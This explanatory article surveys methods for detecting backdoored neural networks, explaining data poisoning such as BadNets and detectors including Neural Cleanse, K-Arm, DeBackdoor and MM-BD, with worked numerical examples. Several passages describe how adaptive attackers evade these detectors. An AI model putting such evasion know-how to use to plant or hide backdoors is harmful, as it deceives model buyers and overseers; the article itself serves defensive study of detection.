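# Detecting backdoored neural networks by comparing suspect and clean models

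## Backdoors, decision boundaries and what a buyer can inspect

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a neural network. The network works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input has a particular pattern or property, called the trigger, the network returns an output the attacker chose. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. The label the attacker chose is called the target class. For example, a backdoored road-sign classifier might recognise ordinary stop signs correctly but label a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign.

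The risk falls on people who use networks they did not train. Training takes more computing power than many organisations have, so they hire a service to do it or download a finished model. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report on a research programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2020. They assume that a third party develops the model and the buyer's procurement office has to validate it. They report that hidden triggers have not so far turned up in real use, and that the programme's teams found no coordinated attack when they ran their detectors on models from public repositories. That finding depends on the quality of the detectors, since a detector that misses some kind of backdoor in the laboratory will miss it in a repository too.

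The suspect model is the network the buyer has to judge. A clean model is a network trained for the same task with no backdoor, and a backdoored model is a network that someone trained or altered to contain a backdoor.

### How a backdoor gets in

The most common way to plant a backdoor is to tamper with the training data. The attacker adds the trigger to a small share of the training pictures and changes their labels to the target class. Training then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce errors over the whole set. *Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) expresses this objective as the sum of two penalties, one for getting normal pictures wrong and one for failing to give the target label when the trigger is present. As long as the trigger hardly ever occurs in normal pictures, reducing one penalty barely raises the other, and a network with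 enough capacity can keep both low.

The share of poisoned pictures can be small. In *SoK*, a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) found that experimenters most often poison 1% or 5% of the training set. In a clean-label attack the attacker leaves the labels correct, so a person who checks the data finds nothing mislabelled.

An attacker who runs the training can also change the training code or edit the finished weights directly. Hiding the backdoor in the network's architecture is possible too, but Reese and colleagues exclude this case because a buyer can compare the delivered architecture with the published one and ask about any difference. A buyer can't check the weights this way, because even two clean training runs produce very different weights if they start from different random points.

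*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced backdoored image classifiers, starts with a user who outsources training by sending a network design to a trainer, who returns the weights. The user does not fully trust the trainer, so she keeps some labelled pictures aside and accepts the model only if its accuracy on them reaches a target, but the trainer may do anything that passes this check.

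Their first experiment used MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where they had verified that clean pictures are always dark. They tried all 90 combinations of a source digit and a different target digit. Error on clean pictures rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over an honestly trained network, and in some cases it fell slightly. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, was at least 99.91%.

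In the road-sign tests, the triggers were a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored models classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs carrying a trigger as speed limits. On signs without a trigger, their average accuracy was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the clean model. The bomb backdoor was the least well hidden, because that model's accuracy on speed-limit signs without a trigger was 76.3%, compared with 88.3% for the clean model. A buyer with a clean model for comparison might have questioned that difference, but one with only an overall accuracy target would probably have accepted the backdoored model.

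Gu and colleagues also simulated a victim retraining the last layers of a backdoored US traffic sign classifier on Swedish signs. The backdoor survived in weakened form: the retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while a clean network retrained in the same way scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The 25% drop highlighted in the paper comes from a version in which they amplified the backdoor's internal signal, which reduced accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%.

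Measuring accuracy would not reveal the backdoor even to a careful buyer, because accuracy is an average over the pictures the buyer has, and none of them contains the trigger. Testing a million more pictures without the trigger would not help.

### The corner pixel

A toy version of the single-pixel attack shows what the buyer could measure instead. It needs a few definitions.

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. If z<sub>k</sub>(x) is the logit of class k for picture x, the softmax function computes the probability of class k by dividing exp(z<sub>k</sub>(x)) by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. This leaves the order of the classes unchanged. A class's margin is its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. With only two classes, a margin of 4 corresponds to a probability of about 98%.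 The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes, and the winning class's margin is zero there.

Suppose two classifiers choose between class A and the target class T, using scores that are weighted sums of pixel values. Each pixel runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The classifiers differ only in the weight they give the corner pixel, which is 0 in the clean classifier and 6 in favour of T in the backdoored one.

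Consider a picture of class A with a dark corner and a margin of 4. If someone raises the corner pixel to a value p, the margin in the clean classifier stays at 4, whatever p is. In the backdoored classifier it becomes

4 − 6p,

which reaches zero at p = 4/6, or about 0.67. Past that point the label flips to T, and with a fully white corner T leads by 2. On every picture where the corner pixel is 0, the two classifiers return the same logits, hence the same labels and the same accuracy to the last decimal. No test set of dark-cornered pictures can separate them.

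The toy example also shows why an ASR can be below 100%. A white corner flips the label of every class A picture whose margin is below 6, but a picture with a margin of 7 keeps its label.

Poisoning has shortened the distance to the boundary with the target class. Suppose that no other pixel can move the margin by more than 0.1. Changing the clean classifier's label for the picture then requires turning at least 40 pixels from black to white or the reverse. In the backdoored classifier, it is enough to change one pixel by two thirds of the black-to-white range, a change sixty times smaller, and the same pixel works for almost every picture.

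A defender can look for that route without knowing where it runs. For each class, she searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign many different pictures to that class. In the toy, this finds the corner pixel. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) calls the route a shortcut, now the usual term. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) explains that searching for a trigger amounts to searching for the smallest adversarial patch, a sticker-like pattern that forces a wrong label. It also states the assumption behind this search, which is that such patches tend to be large in clean models while triggers tend to be small. People have observed this in the networks they have tried, but nobody has proven it holds in general, so the search can flag a clean model that has a small patch or miss a backdoor with a large trigger.

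Searching for small input changes that flip a network's label can raise false alarms, because clean networks have such weaknesses too. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network with no backdoor gets them wrong. When a small patch changes the label, the defender can't tell from the label alone whether an attacker planted the weakness or it arose in training. Reese and colleagues describe false alarms as a major problem throughout their programme, often because a detector had found only a badly learned class. To keep such cases out, their test team made its models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as it reasonably could, but the confusion persisted. They also describe "natural trojans", shortcuts that a network learns without an attacker, such as associating cows with grass.

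Some backdoors, however, leave no short route across the decision boundary. A semantic backdoor responds to a natural kind of picture, so the search has no added pattern to recover. Certain backdoor constructions have been proven undetectable.

### What the buyer has to work with

How well a defender can search for a backdoor depends first on what the suspect model returns. The most restrictive case is a remote service that returns only hard labels, meaning the predicted class. That is still enough to find the single-pixel trigger in the toy example. MNIST images have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so she can light each one in turn and will see the label flip within 784 queries. But if the trigger were four particular pixels that act only when all are lit, she would have about 15.6 billion sets to try. Methods that rely on hard labels therefore have to look for some broader disturbance that the backdoor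 causes.

The buyer learns more from logits than from labels. Raising the corner pixel to just 0.1 reduces the margin from 4 to 3.4, so she can see the slope long before the label changes. Access to the weights gives her still more information. She can compute the gradient, which is how fast a score changes with each pixel, for all pixels at once, and let an optimisation procedure follow it downhill. She can also inspect the weights directly. In the toy example she could read off the 6, but a real network has millions of weights, and a backdoor can be spread over many of them.

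Su and colleagues object that most detectors for finished models need the logits or the weights, which a buyer may not get. Their own method needs only hard labels and a small set of clean pictures covering every class. Abad and colleagues treat access to some trusted clean data as a standard assumption in the field. The requirement is fairly mild for a buyer, who presumably already has pictures to classify.

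The original training data and the recipe (the architecture, the settings, the number of passes over the data) are much harder to get. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) lists four things that determine which defences are possible: the training data, a clean validation set, control over the training and access to the model's parameters. A buyer has the training data if the supplier trained the model on her own data, but usually not if she downloaded the model from a public repository.

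A defender who has the training data and recipe can train clean models and measure how far the suspect model differs from them. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) gives the defender 14 clean and 14 poisoned models for this purpose. She cannot just retrain the model and check whether the weights match, because parallel hardware and numerical effects make it impossible or very expensive to repeat a training run exactly. Even honestly trained copies therefore differ, and a supplier can hide a backdoor within that variation. To interpret the suspect's distance from a clean model, the defender needs to know how far clean models usually are from one another.

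An obvious objection to this approach is that a buyer who can produce 14 clean copies of a model has little need of a supplier. Abad and colleagues make a related point when they call the dependence on auxiliary models unrealistic for large networks. Berta and colleagues answer the objection by making their defender a consumer protection authority. It picks a small task, commissions a model for it as an ordinary customer would, and judges the supplier by the result. This does not help someone who already has a large model and wants to know whether it has a backdoor.

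All of this happens before the model goes into service. A defender can also filter inputs as they come in. A filter called STRIP overlays each incoming picture with other pictures and measures how much the predicted class varies. Blending usually changes the prediction for an ordinary picture, but a strong trigger keeps it the same, so STRIP flags inputs whose predictions stay unusually steady. Filtering has the advantage that the trigger is present in the data during an attack, whereas an inspector has to find signs of it without ever having seen it. But the filter has to run on every input, often under time pressure, and it reveals nothing about the model until somebody attacks. Inspection gives the buyer an answer while she can still refuse delivery. Nearly 60% of the defences in Abad and colleagues' survey work on the finished model, and they think the field relies too heavily on this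 approach, since a defence at this stage assumes that the attack has already succeeded.

### Scoring a detector

Most inspection methods give the suspect model a single score, with higher scores being more suspicious. Researchers test these methods on models they already know to be clean or backdoored. Suppose a detector gives four clean models scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four backdoored models scores of 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

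AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Four backdoored and four clean models make 16 pairs, and the backdoored model scores higher in all but one, where it scores 0.4 and the clean model scores 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 15/16, or about 0.94, while guessing would give 0.5.

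A buyer needs a verdict, so someone has to set a threshold above which a model counts as backdoored. The true positive rate is the share of backdoored models that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Youden's J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

| Threshold | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate | Youden's J |
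|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The AUROC is 0.94 in every row because it depends only on how the detector ranks the models. A detector can rank models well and still be useless if its threshold is badly placed, as in the last row. With equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so a J of 0.75 gives an accuracy of 0.875.

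The thresholds 0.35 and 0.65 tie for the best J, but at 0.35 the detector flags a clean model as backdoored, while at 0.65 it misses a backdoored one. Berta and colleagues choose the threshold that maximises J on models of known status and break ties by taking the highest range of thresholds, which here would mean 0.65. They note that an authority with other priorities could use a different measure. With 14 clean and 14 backdoored models, each error lowers J by 0.07, so a J of 0.93 and a J of 0.86 differ by one error.

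Neither AUROC nor J depends on how common backdoors are, so they are useful for comparing detectors but less useful for deciding what to do about an alarm. About half of the 19,264 models that the IARPA programme generated for its tests contained a backdoor, and the proportion among the models a buyer sees is presumably different. If 10 models in 1,000 were backdoored, the threshold of 0.35 would catch all 10 but also flag about 248 clean ones, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. The threshold of 0.65 gave no false alarms, but this result is based on only four clean models. A detector that wrongly flags half of all clean models would still give no false alarms on four of them about one time in sixteen.

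## Neural Cleanse: measuring the smallest change that reaches each class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first widely used test for backdoors in finished models, based on the kind of search that finds the corner pixel. The defender needs the model's weights and a set of correctly labelled clean pictures. For each class, she searches for the smallest trigger that makes the model assign pictures of all the other classes to that class, then checks whether one class needed a far smaller trigger than the rest. The search is called trigger inversion because it works backwards from the model's behaviour to an input pattern.

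### The search for one class

A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern, Δ, holds a colour for every pixel. The mask, m, holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern covers the picture there. For row i, column j and colour channel c, the altered picture x′ is

x′<sub>i,j,c</sub> = (1 − m<sub>i,j</sub>) · x<sub>i,j,c</sub> + m<sub>i,j</sub> · Δ<sub>i,j,c</sub>.

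Where the mask is 0, the picture stays as it was, and where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the picture. A real sticker would need only zeros and ones, but the defender allows values in between so that they can optimize the mask with gradients.

For a class t, the search looks for the m and Δ that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over the clean pictures. Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered picture, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to class t. The loss is 0.01 when that probability is 99% and 4.6 when it is 1%. The second term, |m|, is the sum of all the mask values (its L1 norm), so a solid 4 × 4 square has a size of 16.

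The number λ sets how heavily the search penalizes larger masks. If λ is too high, the search settles on an empty mask that changes nothing, and if it is too low, the mask can cover the whole picture. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean pictures end up in class t. The search therefore normally finds a working trigger for every class, even in a clean model, so only the size of the mask can indicate a backdoor.

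In the corner-pixel example, the mask for class T would cover only part of one pixel, while the mask for class A would have to cover dozens of pixels.

### Finding the odd class out

A mask's size means little by itself because it depends on image resolution and on how different the classes are. Wang and colleagues recovered a mask of size 12 from a backdoored digit classifier and one of size 171 from a backdoored face recogniser with larger images. They therefore compare each class's mask size with those of the other classes in the same model.

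Suppose a model has ten classes, with mask sizes of 12, 48, 50, 52, 53, 55, 56, 58, 60 and 62. The median is 54. The distances from the median are 42, 6, 4, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and their median, called the median absolute deviation, is 4. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives 5.93, which is comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. The anomaly index of a class is its distance from the median divided by 5.93, so the smallest mask has an index of 42/5.93, or 7.1. A class is usually flagged if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. In this model, that means any mask smaller than about 42.

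Using medians helps because an outlier barely affects them. With the mean (50.6) and the ordinary standard deviation (13.5), the same class would score only 2.9, because its own small mask inflates the standard deviation.

The test needs no clean model because it compares each class with the other nine. All ten classes come from the same training run, so the test avoids the differences between honest runs that complicate a comparison with clean models. But the defender has to assume that most classes are clean, and she needs a fair number of them. With two classes the test can never raise an alarm, because the two mask sizes are equally far from their median and, if they differ at all, each has an index of 1/1.4826, or about 0.67.

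### What it found and what it cost

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models. They trained four themselves, for digits, road signs and two face recognition tasks, using a white square covering about 1% of the image as the trigger. The other two were face recognition models shared by the inventors of a different attack. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while their clean counterparts were all below 2.

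The method also identifies the target class, but less reliably. In a backdoored face recogniser with 1,283 classes, it flagged the right class along with 23 clean ones. Some false positives are expected by chance. If the mask sizes of clean classes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of them, or 29 of the 1,283, would fall below the cutoff. But the method did not flag the clean version of the same model, so chance may not be the whole explanation.

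The recovered triggers worked at least as well as the attackers' own but did not always match them. For the digits and road signs, the search found a patch in the right corner with a size of 12 or 14.7, compared with 16 for the original. In the two shared models, it found patterns in a different place, about a tenth of the original size or less. A recovered trigger is therefore evidence that a shortcut exists, but it only sometimes resembles the trigger the attacker will use.

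The search took 14.6 seconds per class on the 1,283-class model, or 5.2 hours in all, and up to 17 days on more complex models. Wang and colleagues reduced the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping the searches early, then finishing them only for the 100 classes with the smallest masks and a random sample used to estimate the normal spread of mask sizes.

### Where the comparison breaks down

If every class has its own backdoor, all the masks are small and none stands out. Mask sizes of 10, 11, 11, 12, 12, 12, 13, 13, 14 and 14 would give the smallest an index of only 1.3, although each of them is about as small as the suspicious 12 in the earlier example. Wang and colleagues found that detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 road-sign classes had a backdoor. On the digits, they could detect backdoors in up to 3 of the 10 classes. Most of their models could hold a trigger for every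 class with no loss of accuracy, so an attacker gives up little by doing this. The inversion still recovered the correct triggers, so a defender who looked at the masks herself might have become suspicious even though the outlier test flagged nothing.

A large trigger causes a different problem, because the mask for the target class grows until it is about as large as the others. If the smallest mask in the first example were 45 instead of 12, its index would be 1.5. In the road-sign model, the target class fell within the normal range once the trigger exceeded 14 × 14 pixels in a 32 × 32 picture. The limit depends on the task, and was 18% of the picture for digits and 39% for the large face recogniser. Wang and colleagues point out that people can spot a large sticker more easily, but this doesn't apply to a faint pattern spread over the whole picture.

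Some triggers vary with the input. For instance, an attacker may warp each picture slightly, so that different pixels change each time. The search uses one mask and one pattern for all pictures, and there may be no small pair that works for such a trigger.

A backdoor may act only on pictures from one source class. The defender then has to search every pair of source and target classes, or 90 searches for 10 classes and 999,000 for 1,000 classes. Wang and colleagues detected one such backdoor in a digit classifier but did not test the approach at scale.

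### K-Arm

In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) deal mainly with the amount of computation required. Stopping early is risky because optimisation for the target class may progress slowly at first. In the detection competition run by IARPA's TrojAI programme, they found that the target class had the smallest mask after a short warm-up in only 60–70% of backdoored models.

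The K-Arm method borrows from the problem of a gambler trying to find which of K slot machines pays best. Each class, or each pair of source and target classes, is one machine. After two rounds of optimisation on every machine, the program picks one at a time for another round. It chooses at random 30% of the time, so a class whose mask shrinks slowly at first can still be picked. Otherwise it chooses the one with the best score, which favours masks that are already small and masks that have been shrinking quickly.

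K-Arm first discards classes that are unlikely to be the backdoor's target. Poisoned training pictures still show their original objects, so the model learns to associate those objects slightly with the target class. As a result, the target class's logit tends to be high even on clean pictures. In models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, discarding classes without this sign left 20 of 1,000 to search. On seven backdoored and seven clean ImageNet models, K-Arm made no errors and took under four minutes per model, while Neural Cleanse needed more than 55 hours.

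Shen and colleagues also account for natural shortcuts. If two classes resemble each other, a small patch may turn the first into the second, and a similarly small patch usually turns the second into the first, whereas a planted backdoor tends to work in only one direction. They therefore search in both directions and treat a small mask as weaker evidence of a backdoor if the mask for the reverse direction is also small. In rounds two to four of TrojAI, this check raised average accuracy from 78% to 89%, which suggests that natural shortcuts had caused many of the errors.

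K-Arm decides whether a model is backdoored by comparing the smallest mask with a fixed size, 300 for the TrojAI models and 350 for ImageNet, rather than by running an outlier test. It therefore doesn't have to assume that most classes are clean, but someone has to choose the threshold. Shen and colleagues tested their settings on 20 clean and 20 backdoored models. A buyer with a new task and a different picture size would have no comparable set of models.

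In about 10% of the backdoored models sampled, the target class never had the smallest mask, however long the search ran. In tests against an adaptive attacker who tries to get the target class discarded at the start, detection fell from 100% to 70% and then 40% as the attack grew stronger. The models' ordinary accuracy also fell, from 80% to 71% and then 66%. A buyer who checks accuracy would probably notice the drop to 66%.

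### Searching without gradients

Neural Cleanse and K-Arm both search for a trigger by following gradients. Such gradient-based inversion relies on the model responding gradually around the trigger, but *Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a backdoor can work without this gradual response.

A defender could respond by searching for the trigger without gradients. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated annealing, which starts from a random trigger, makes small random changes and keeps those that help. Early on, it also accepts some changes that make the trigger worse, to avoid settling on the first mediocre one. The defender needs only the model's output probabilities and a few dozen clean images.

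Popovic and colleagues score each picture by the target class's probability minus the highest probability of any other class. They pass this difference through a smooth S-shaped curve and average the results across pictures. A trigger that gets closer to flipping a picture's label scores higher even before the label changes. Counting only flipped labels would guide the search badly, because most small improvements to a trigger flip none.

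They also drop the outlier test and judge each trigger by its own success rate, usually with a threshold of 95%, so backdoors can be detected even when every class has one. When each source class had its own target, the method ranked every backdoored model above every clean one for two attacks whose triggers vary by input. The threshold is less reliable. For one of these attacks, on road signs, the backdoored models scored 59% on average and the clean ones 10%, so a 95% threshold would miss a typical backdoored model.

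The defender must also specify in advance which kinds of trigger to look for, such as patches, blended patterns or warps, which is why Popovic and colleagues compare their tool to antivirus software. Without a comparison between classes, the defender needs another way to limit the trigger's size. On the digit images, a patch of 10 × 10 pixels can cover the number, which makes clean models look backdoored.

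Their tests covered eight attacks but not Gradient Shaping, so we don't know how well the reply works against it. Simulated annealing avoids gradients, but a candidate trigger must still be nearly correct to score better than a random one.

The other response is to stop relying on inversion alone, as the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) recommends. Reese and colleagues report that IARPA's TrojAI programme settled on two approaches, trigger inversion and weight analysis. By Zhu and colleagues' count, inversion won nine of eleven rounds and weight analysis won the other two.

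### Inversion in recent evaluations

Neural Cleanse still does well on the backdoors it was designed for. In a comparison by Popovic and colleagues, it detected between 75% and 100% of models with a patch trigger that works on every class, with no false alarms. It detected at most 23% when the patch worked on only one source class. It detected none of the models with a semantic backdoor, such as one that responds to a green meadow behind a ram, while Popovic and colleagues' own method detected all of them. They took most of the figures for rival methods from an earlier paper, so those figures are not an independent replication.

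Abad and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors on models they had poisoned themselves. The detectors found two of the attacks, including BadNets, across different architectures, but missed Narcissus, a clean-label attack, even in models where the attack had worked. They used each detector's default settings, which they say may understate what a careful user could achieve. But a buyer who doesn't know the attack has little basis for tuning the detectors, so her results may be close to theirs.

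The method transfers less easily to newer kinds of model. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applies it to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, after adapting CLIP to a classification task. Neural Cleanse found triggers that worked more than 99% of the time in both clean and backdoored models, and the paper concludes that the method can't tell them apart. But the adjustment of λ is meant to produce high success rates, so they are weak evidence. Mask size still seems to carry some signal, since the reported gap between the suspicious class and the others was about 7,500 in the clean model and 13,000 to 20,000 in the backdoored ones. The gap in the clean model shows that it too can have a class that is unusually easy to reach. *InverTune* (2025) instead runs the inversion on CLIP's internal representation of pictures, and reports that this also recovers triggers spread over the whole image.

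Text adds another difficulty because a word can't be changed by a small amount. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tests inversion on language models that classify text. In its tests, several older methods recovered a trigger of one token (a word or piece of a word) only for some combinations of model, dataset and poisoning rate. They fell furthest behind the paper's own method on the three-word trigger "Tell me seriously".

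## Margin statistics: how confidently a model can be pushed into each class

Trigger inversion works best when the defender correctly guesses the form of the trigger. Some detectors avoid this guesswork by measuring the decision boundary or the logits directly. They assume that any backdoor must distort these, whatever its trigger looks like.

### How a backdoor moves the boundary

Edraki, Karim and colleagues built Odysseus, a collection of 3,460 models, about half of them clean, to study this distortion (*Odyssey*, 2020). They trained more than 1,000 models on each of three sets of small pictures: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale clothes) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles). The triggers were 47 patterns, mostly covering 1% to 3% of the picture at a random position, and several colour filters that change the whole picture. Some models send every triggered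 picture to one target class (many-to-one). Others send each class to a different target (many-to-many), so no single class stands out for Neural Cleanse to detect. A third group mixes the two.

Edraki and colleagues use "margin" to mean the average distance from a clean picture to the nearest point on the decision boundary, not the winning class's lead in logits. In a classifier that adds up weighted pixel values, a picture's distance from the boundary is its lead divided by the length of the weight vector. Suppose that in the corner-pixel example the other 783 pixels each have a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and that pixel values have no limits. The clean classifier's weight vector then has a length of about 2.8, so a picture with a lead of 4 is 4/2.8, or 1.43, from the boundary. The backdoor's weight of 6 raises the length to about 6.6, which cuts the distance to 0.60 although the lead is still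 4.

A deep network has no such formula. Edraki and colleagues therefore used DeepFool, a method that treats the boundary near a picture as flat, takes the shortest step to it and repeats this until the label changes. They also measured models from the first round of the TrojAI competition. The average distances were:

| Models | Clean | Many-to-one | Many-to-many | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 0 | 5.73 | 3.44 | – | – |
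| MNIST | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.269 | 0.243 | 0.285 | 0.270 |

Many-to-one backdoors brought the boundary closer in all four collections, by 40% in the TrojAI round but by less than 3% on CIFAR-10. Many-to-many backdoors moved it further away on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Edraki and colleagues believe the triggered pictures in those models act as a regulariser, a constraint during training that keeps the boundary smoother. A buyer therefore can't identify a backdoored model from its average distance to the boundary alone.

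In backdoored models, the direction of the shortest path to the boundary varied less from image to image than in clean models, so a single change can move many images across the boundary.

The detector looks for that change using 40 clean pictures per class. It finds the shortest route to a misclassification for each picture, adds up the directions of all these routes, and scales the sum to a fixed length. It applies the result to the whole batch and repeats these steps up to ten times, stopping early if the model misclassifies half the batch. It then adds the same change to all the remaining clean pictures and flags the model if at least half of them are misclassified. Many-to-many backdoors pose no special difficulty because the detector never compares classes.

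The detector classified 98.7% of the CIFAR-10 models correctly, compared with 66.8% for Neural Cleanse. Its accuracy was 86.4% on MNIST and 85.3% on Fashion-MNIST, and it wrongly flagged about a fifth of the clean MNIST models. On TrojAI, its accuracy fell from 85% in round 0 to 73% in round 2 and 61% in round 3. The round 3 models had gone through adversarial training, in which a network is trained on correctly labelled adversarial examples to make it resist them. Edraki and colleagues think this alters the boundary, but they also had only five pictures per class in that round, too few to find the right direction. The Odysseus models may be easier to judge than those a buyer would meet, because 15% to 20% of the pictures in their training sets were poisoned.

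### MM-BD: the largest margin a class can reach

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, a different team from the one behind Neural Cleanse, return to the margin as a lead in logits. They ask how large each class's margin can become on any input at all. If g<sub>c</sub>(x) is the logit of class c for input x, the maximum margin of that class is

r<sub>c</sub> = max<sub>x</sub> [ g<sub>c</sub>(x) − max<sub>k≠c</sub> g<sub>k</sub>(x) ],

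where x can be any array of permitted pixel values. The program starts from random noise and follows the gradient uphill until the margin almost stops growing. It does this from 30 random starting points for each class and keeps the largest margin it finds.

The second step tests whether the largest of these values is an outlier. With K classes, the program sets the largest value aside and fits a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve for positive numbers with a longer right tail, to the other K − 1. Let H be the share of the fitted distribution that lies below the largest value. The p-value is

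p = 1 − H<sup>K−1</sup>,

and the program flags the model if p is below 0.05. The exponent allows for the fact that the largest of several ordinary values is usually fairly high. With ten classes and H = 0.99, p is 1 − 0.99<sup>9</sup>, or about 0.086, and the model passes. With H = 0.999, p is about 0.009, and the program names the class with the largest margin as the backdoor's target.

The defender needs the model's weights but no clean images, because the search starts from noise and the other classes provide the comparison. The defender also doesn't need to know the trigger type or which source classes it works on.

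Wang, Xiang and colleagues attribute the inflated margin to the trigger's repetition. Birds in training pictures differ in species, pose and lighting, but the trigger is much the same in every poisoned picture, so the network learns it too well. The trigger also has to override everything in the picture that points to the true class, which raises the target class's logit and lowers all the others.

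They illustrate this with a classifier that uses weighted sums. Suppose training gives every picture a margin of at least τ for its label. On a clean picture of class A, A's score then exceeds the target T's by at least τ. Once the trigger is added, T's score must exceed A's by at least τ, so the trigger alone has to shift the difference by at least 2τ. In the corner-pixel example, if τ were 4, the corner pixel would need a weight of at least 8, with 4 to cancel A's lead and 4 to give T its own. The trigger must therefore be powerful, but T won't necessarily have the largest maximum margin, since the ordinary features of a clean class might add up to more than 2τ.

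The CIFAR-10 experiments tested MM-BD and Neural Cleanse on 30 clean models and 30 backdoored models for each of ten attacks. A detection counted only if the program also named the right target class. MM-BD detected 77% to 100% of the backdoored models, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged 13% of the clean ones. Neural Cleanse detected 33% to 100%, did worst on blended patches, and wrongly flagged 43% of the clean models. An average scan took 27 seconds with MM-BD and 308 seconds with Neural Cleanse.

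A false alarm rate of 13% is still well above the nominal 5%. With ten classes, the program has only nine values to fit a distribution to, so its estimate of what is normal is rough. Over a larger set of CIFAR-10 models, a threshold of 0.05 detected 91.3% of the backdoored models and flagged 11.3% of the clean ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 removed the false alarms but cut detection to 82.3%. Youden's J hardly changed, from 0.80 to 0.82, so the choice of threshold depends mainly on which error harms the buyer more.

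A clean model can also have one unusually large margin, for example when one class has far more training pictures than the others. MM-BD tolerated moderate imbalance but raised false alarms when it was severe. A weak backdoor may not raise the margin enough to be detected. MM-BD caught only one of ten models when a clean-label attack worked on 11% of triggered pictures, but caught all ten when the attack worked on 94%. This failure is not very worrying, because a backdoor that rarely works is less useful to the attacker.

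This outlier test, like the one in Neural Cleanse, fails if every class is a target, but the margins can still distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. When Wang, Xiang and colleagues compared ten such backdoored models with ten clean classifiers, the margins separated the two groups almost perfectly. A defender with clean models for the same task could use them to set a fixed threshold on the margin instead of comparing classes.

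An adaptive attacker who controls the training can defeat the test by keeping the target class's maximum margin from standing out. The simplest version of this attack took 62 minutes of extra computing, compared with 35 minutes for the original training, and lost some accuracy and ASR. A stronger version took 642 minutes and produced a model with a p-value of 0.34, far too high to raise suspicion. Its ASR was 96.0% and its accuracy 88.8%, compared with 91.6% for clean models. Wang, Xiang and colleagues stress how slow this is, but eleven hours of computing is not much for a supplier who wants the backdoor to survive inspection. The buyer's best chance would be to notice that the accuracy is about three points low, which requires knowing what a clean model can achieve.

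### Suppressing a class's ordinary features

The maximum margin that MM-BD measures for a class combines the contributions of the trigger and the class's ordinary features, which a defender would like to separate. In the corner-pixel example, suppose that 390 of the other pixels each add 0.1 to the margin of T when lit. Together they can raise it by 39, and the white corner adds another 6. A maximum of 45 might not look odd next to those of other classes, particularly if one of them has very distinctive features. If the defender could stop the search from using the ordinary pixels, the maximum would be 6 for T and 0 for a clean class.

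*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) modifies the search in roughly this way. Two of the three also worked on MM-BD. Their method, CSO, needs about ten clean images per class, which the original search could not use.

For each class, the program first identifies the ordinary features. It runs the clean pictures through the network up to the last convolutional layer, which produces a list of feature values for each picture. It then learns a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for every feature. The network should recognise the class from the features that the mask keeps, but not from the rest.

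The program then repeats the MM-BD search with a penalty. It looks for the input that maximises

margin<sub>c</sub>(x) − λ · C<sub>c</sub>(x),

where C<sub>c</sub>(x) measures how closely the features of x resemble the masked features of the clean pictures. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal, hence the name). The program counts negative values as 0, so the search gains nothing by making x the opposite of an ordinary picture. The outlier test then uses the margin at the resulting input, without the penalty.

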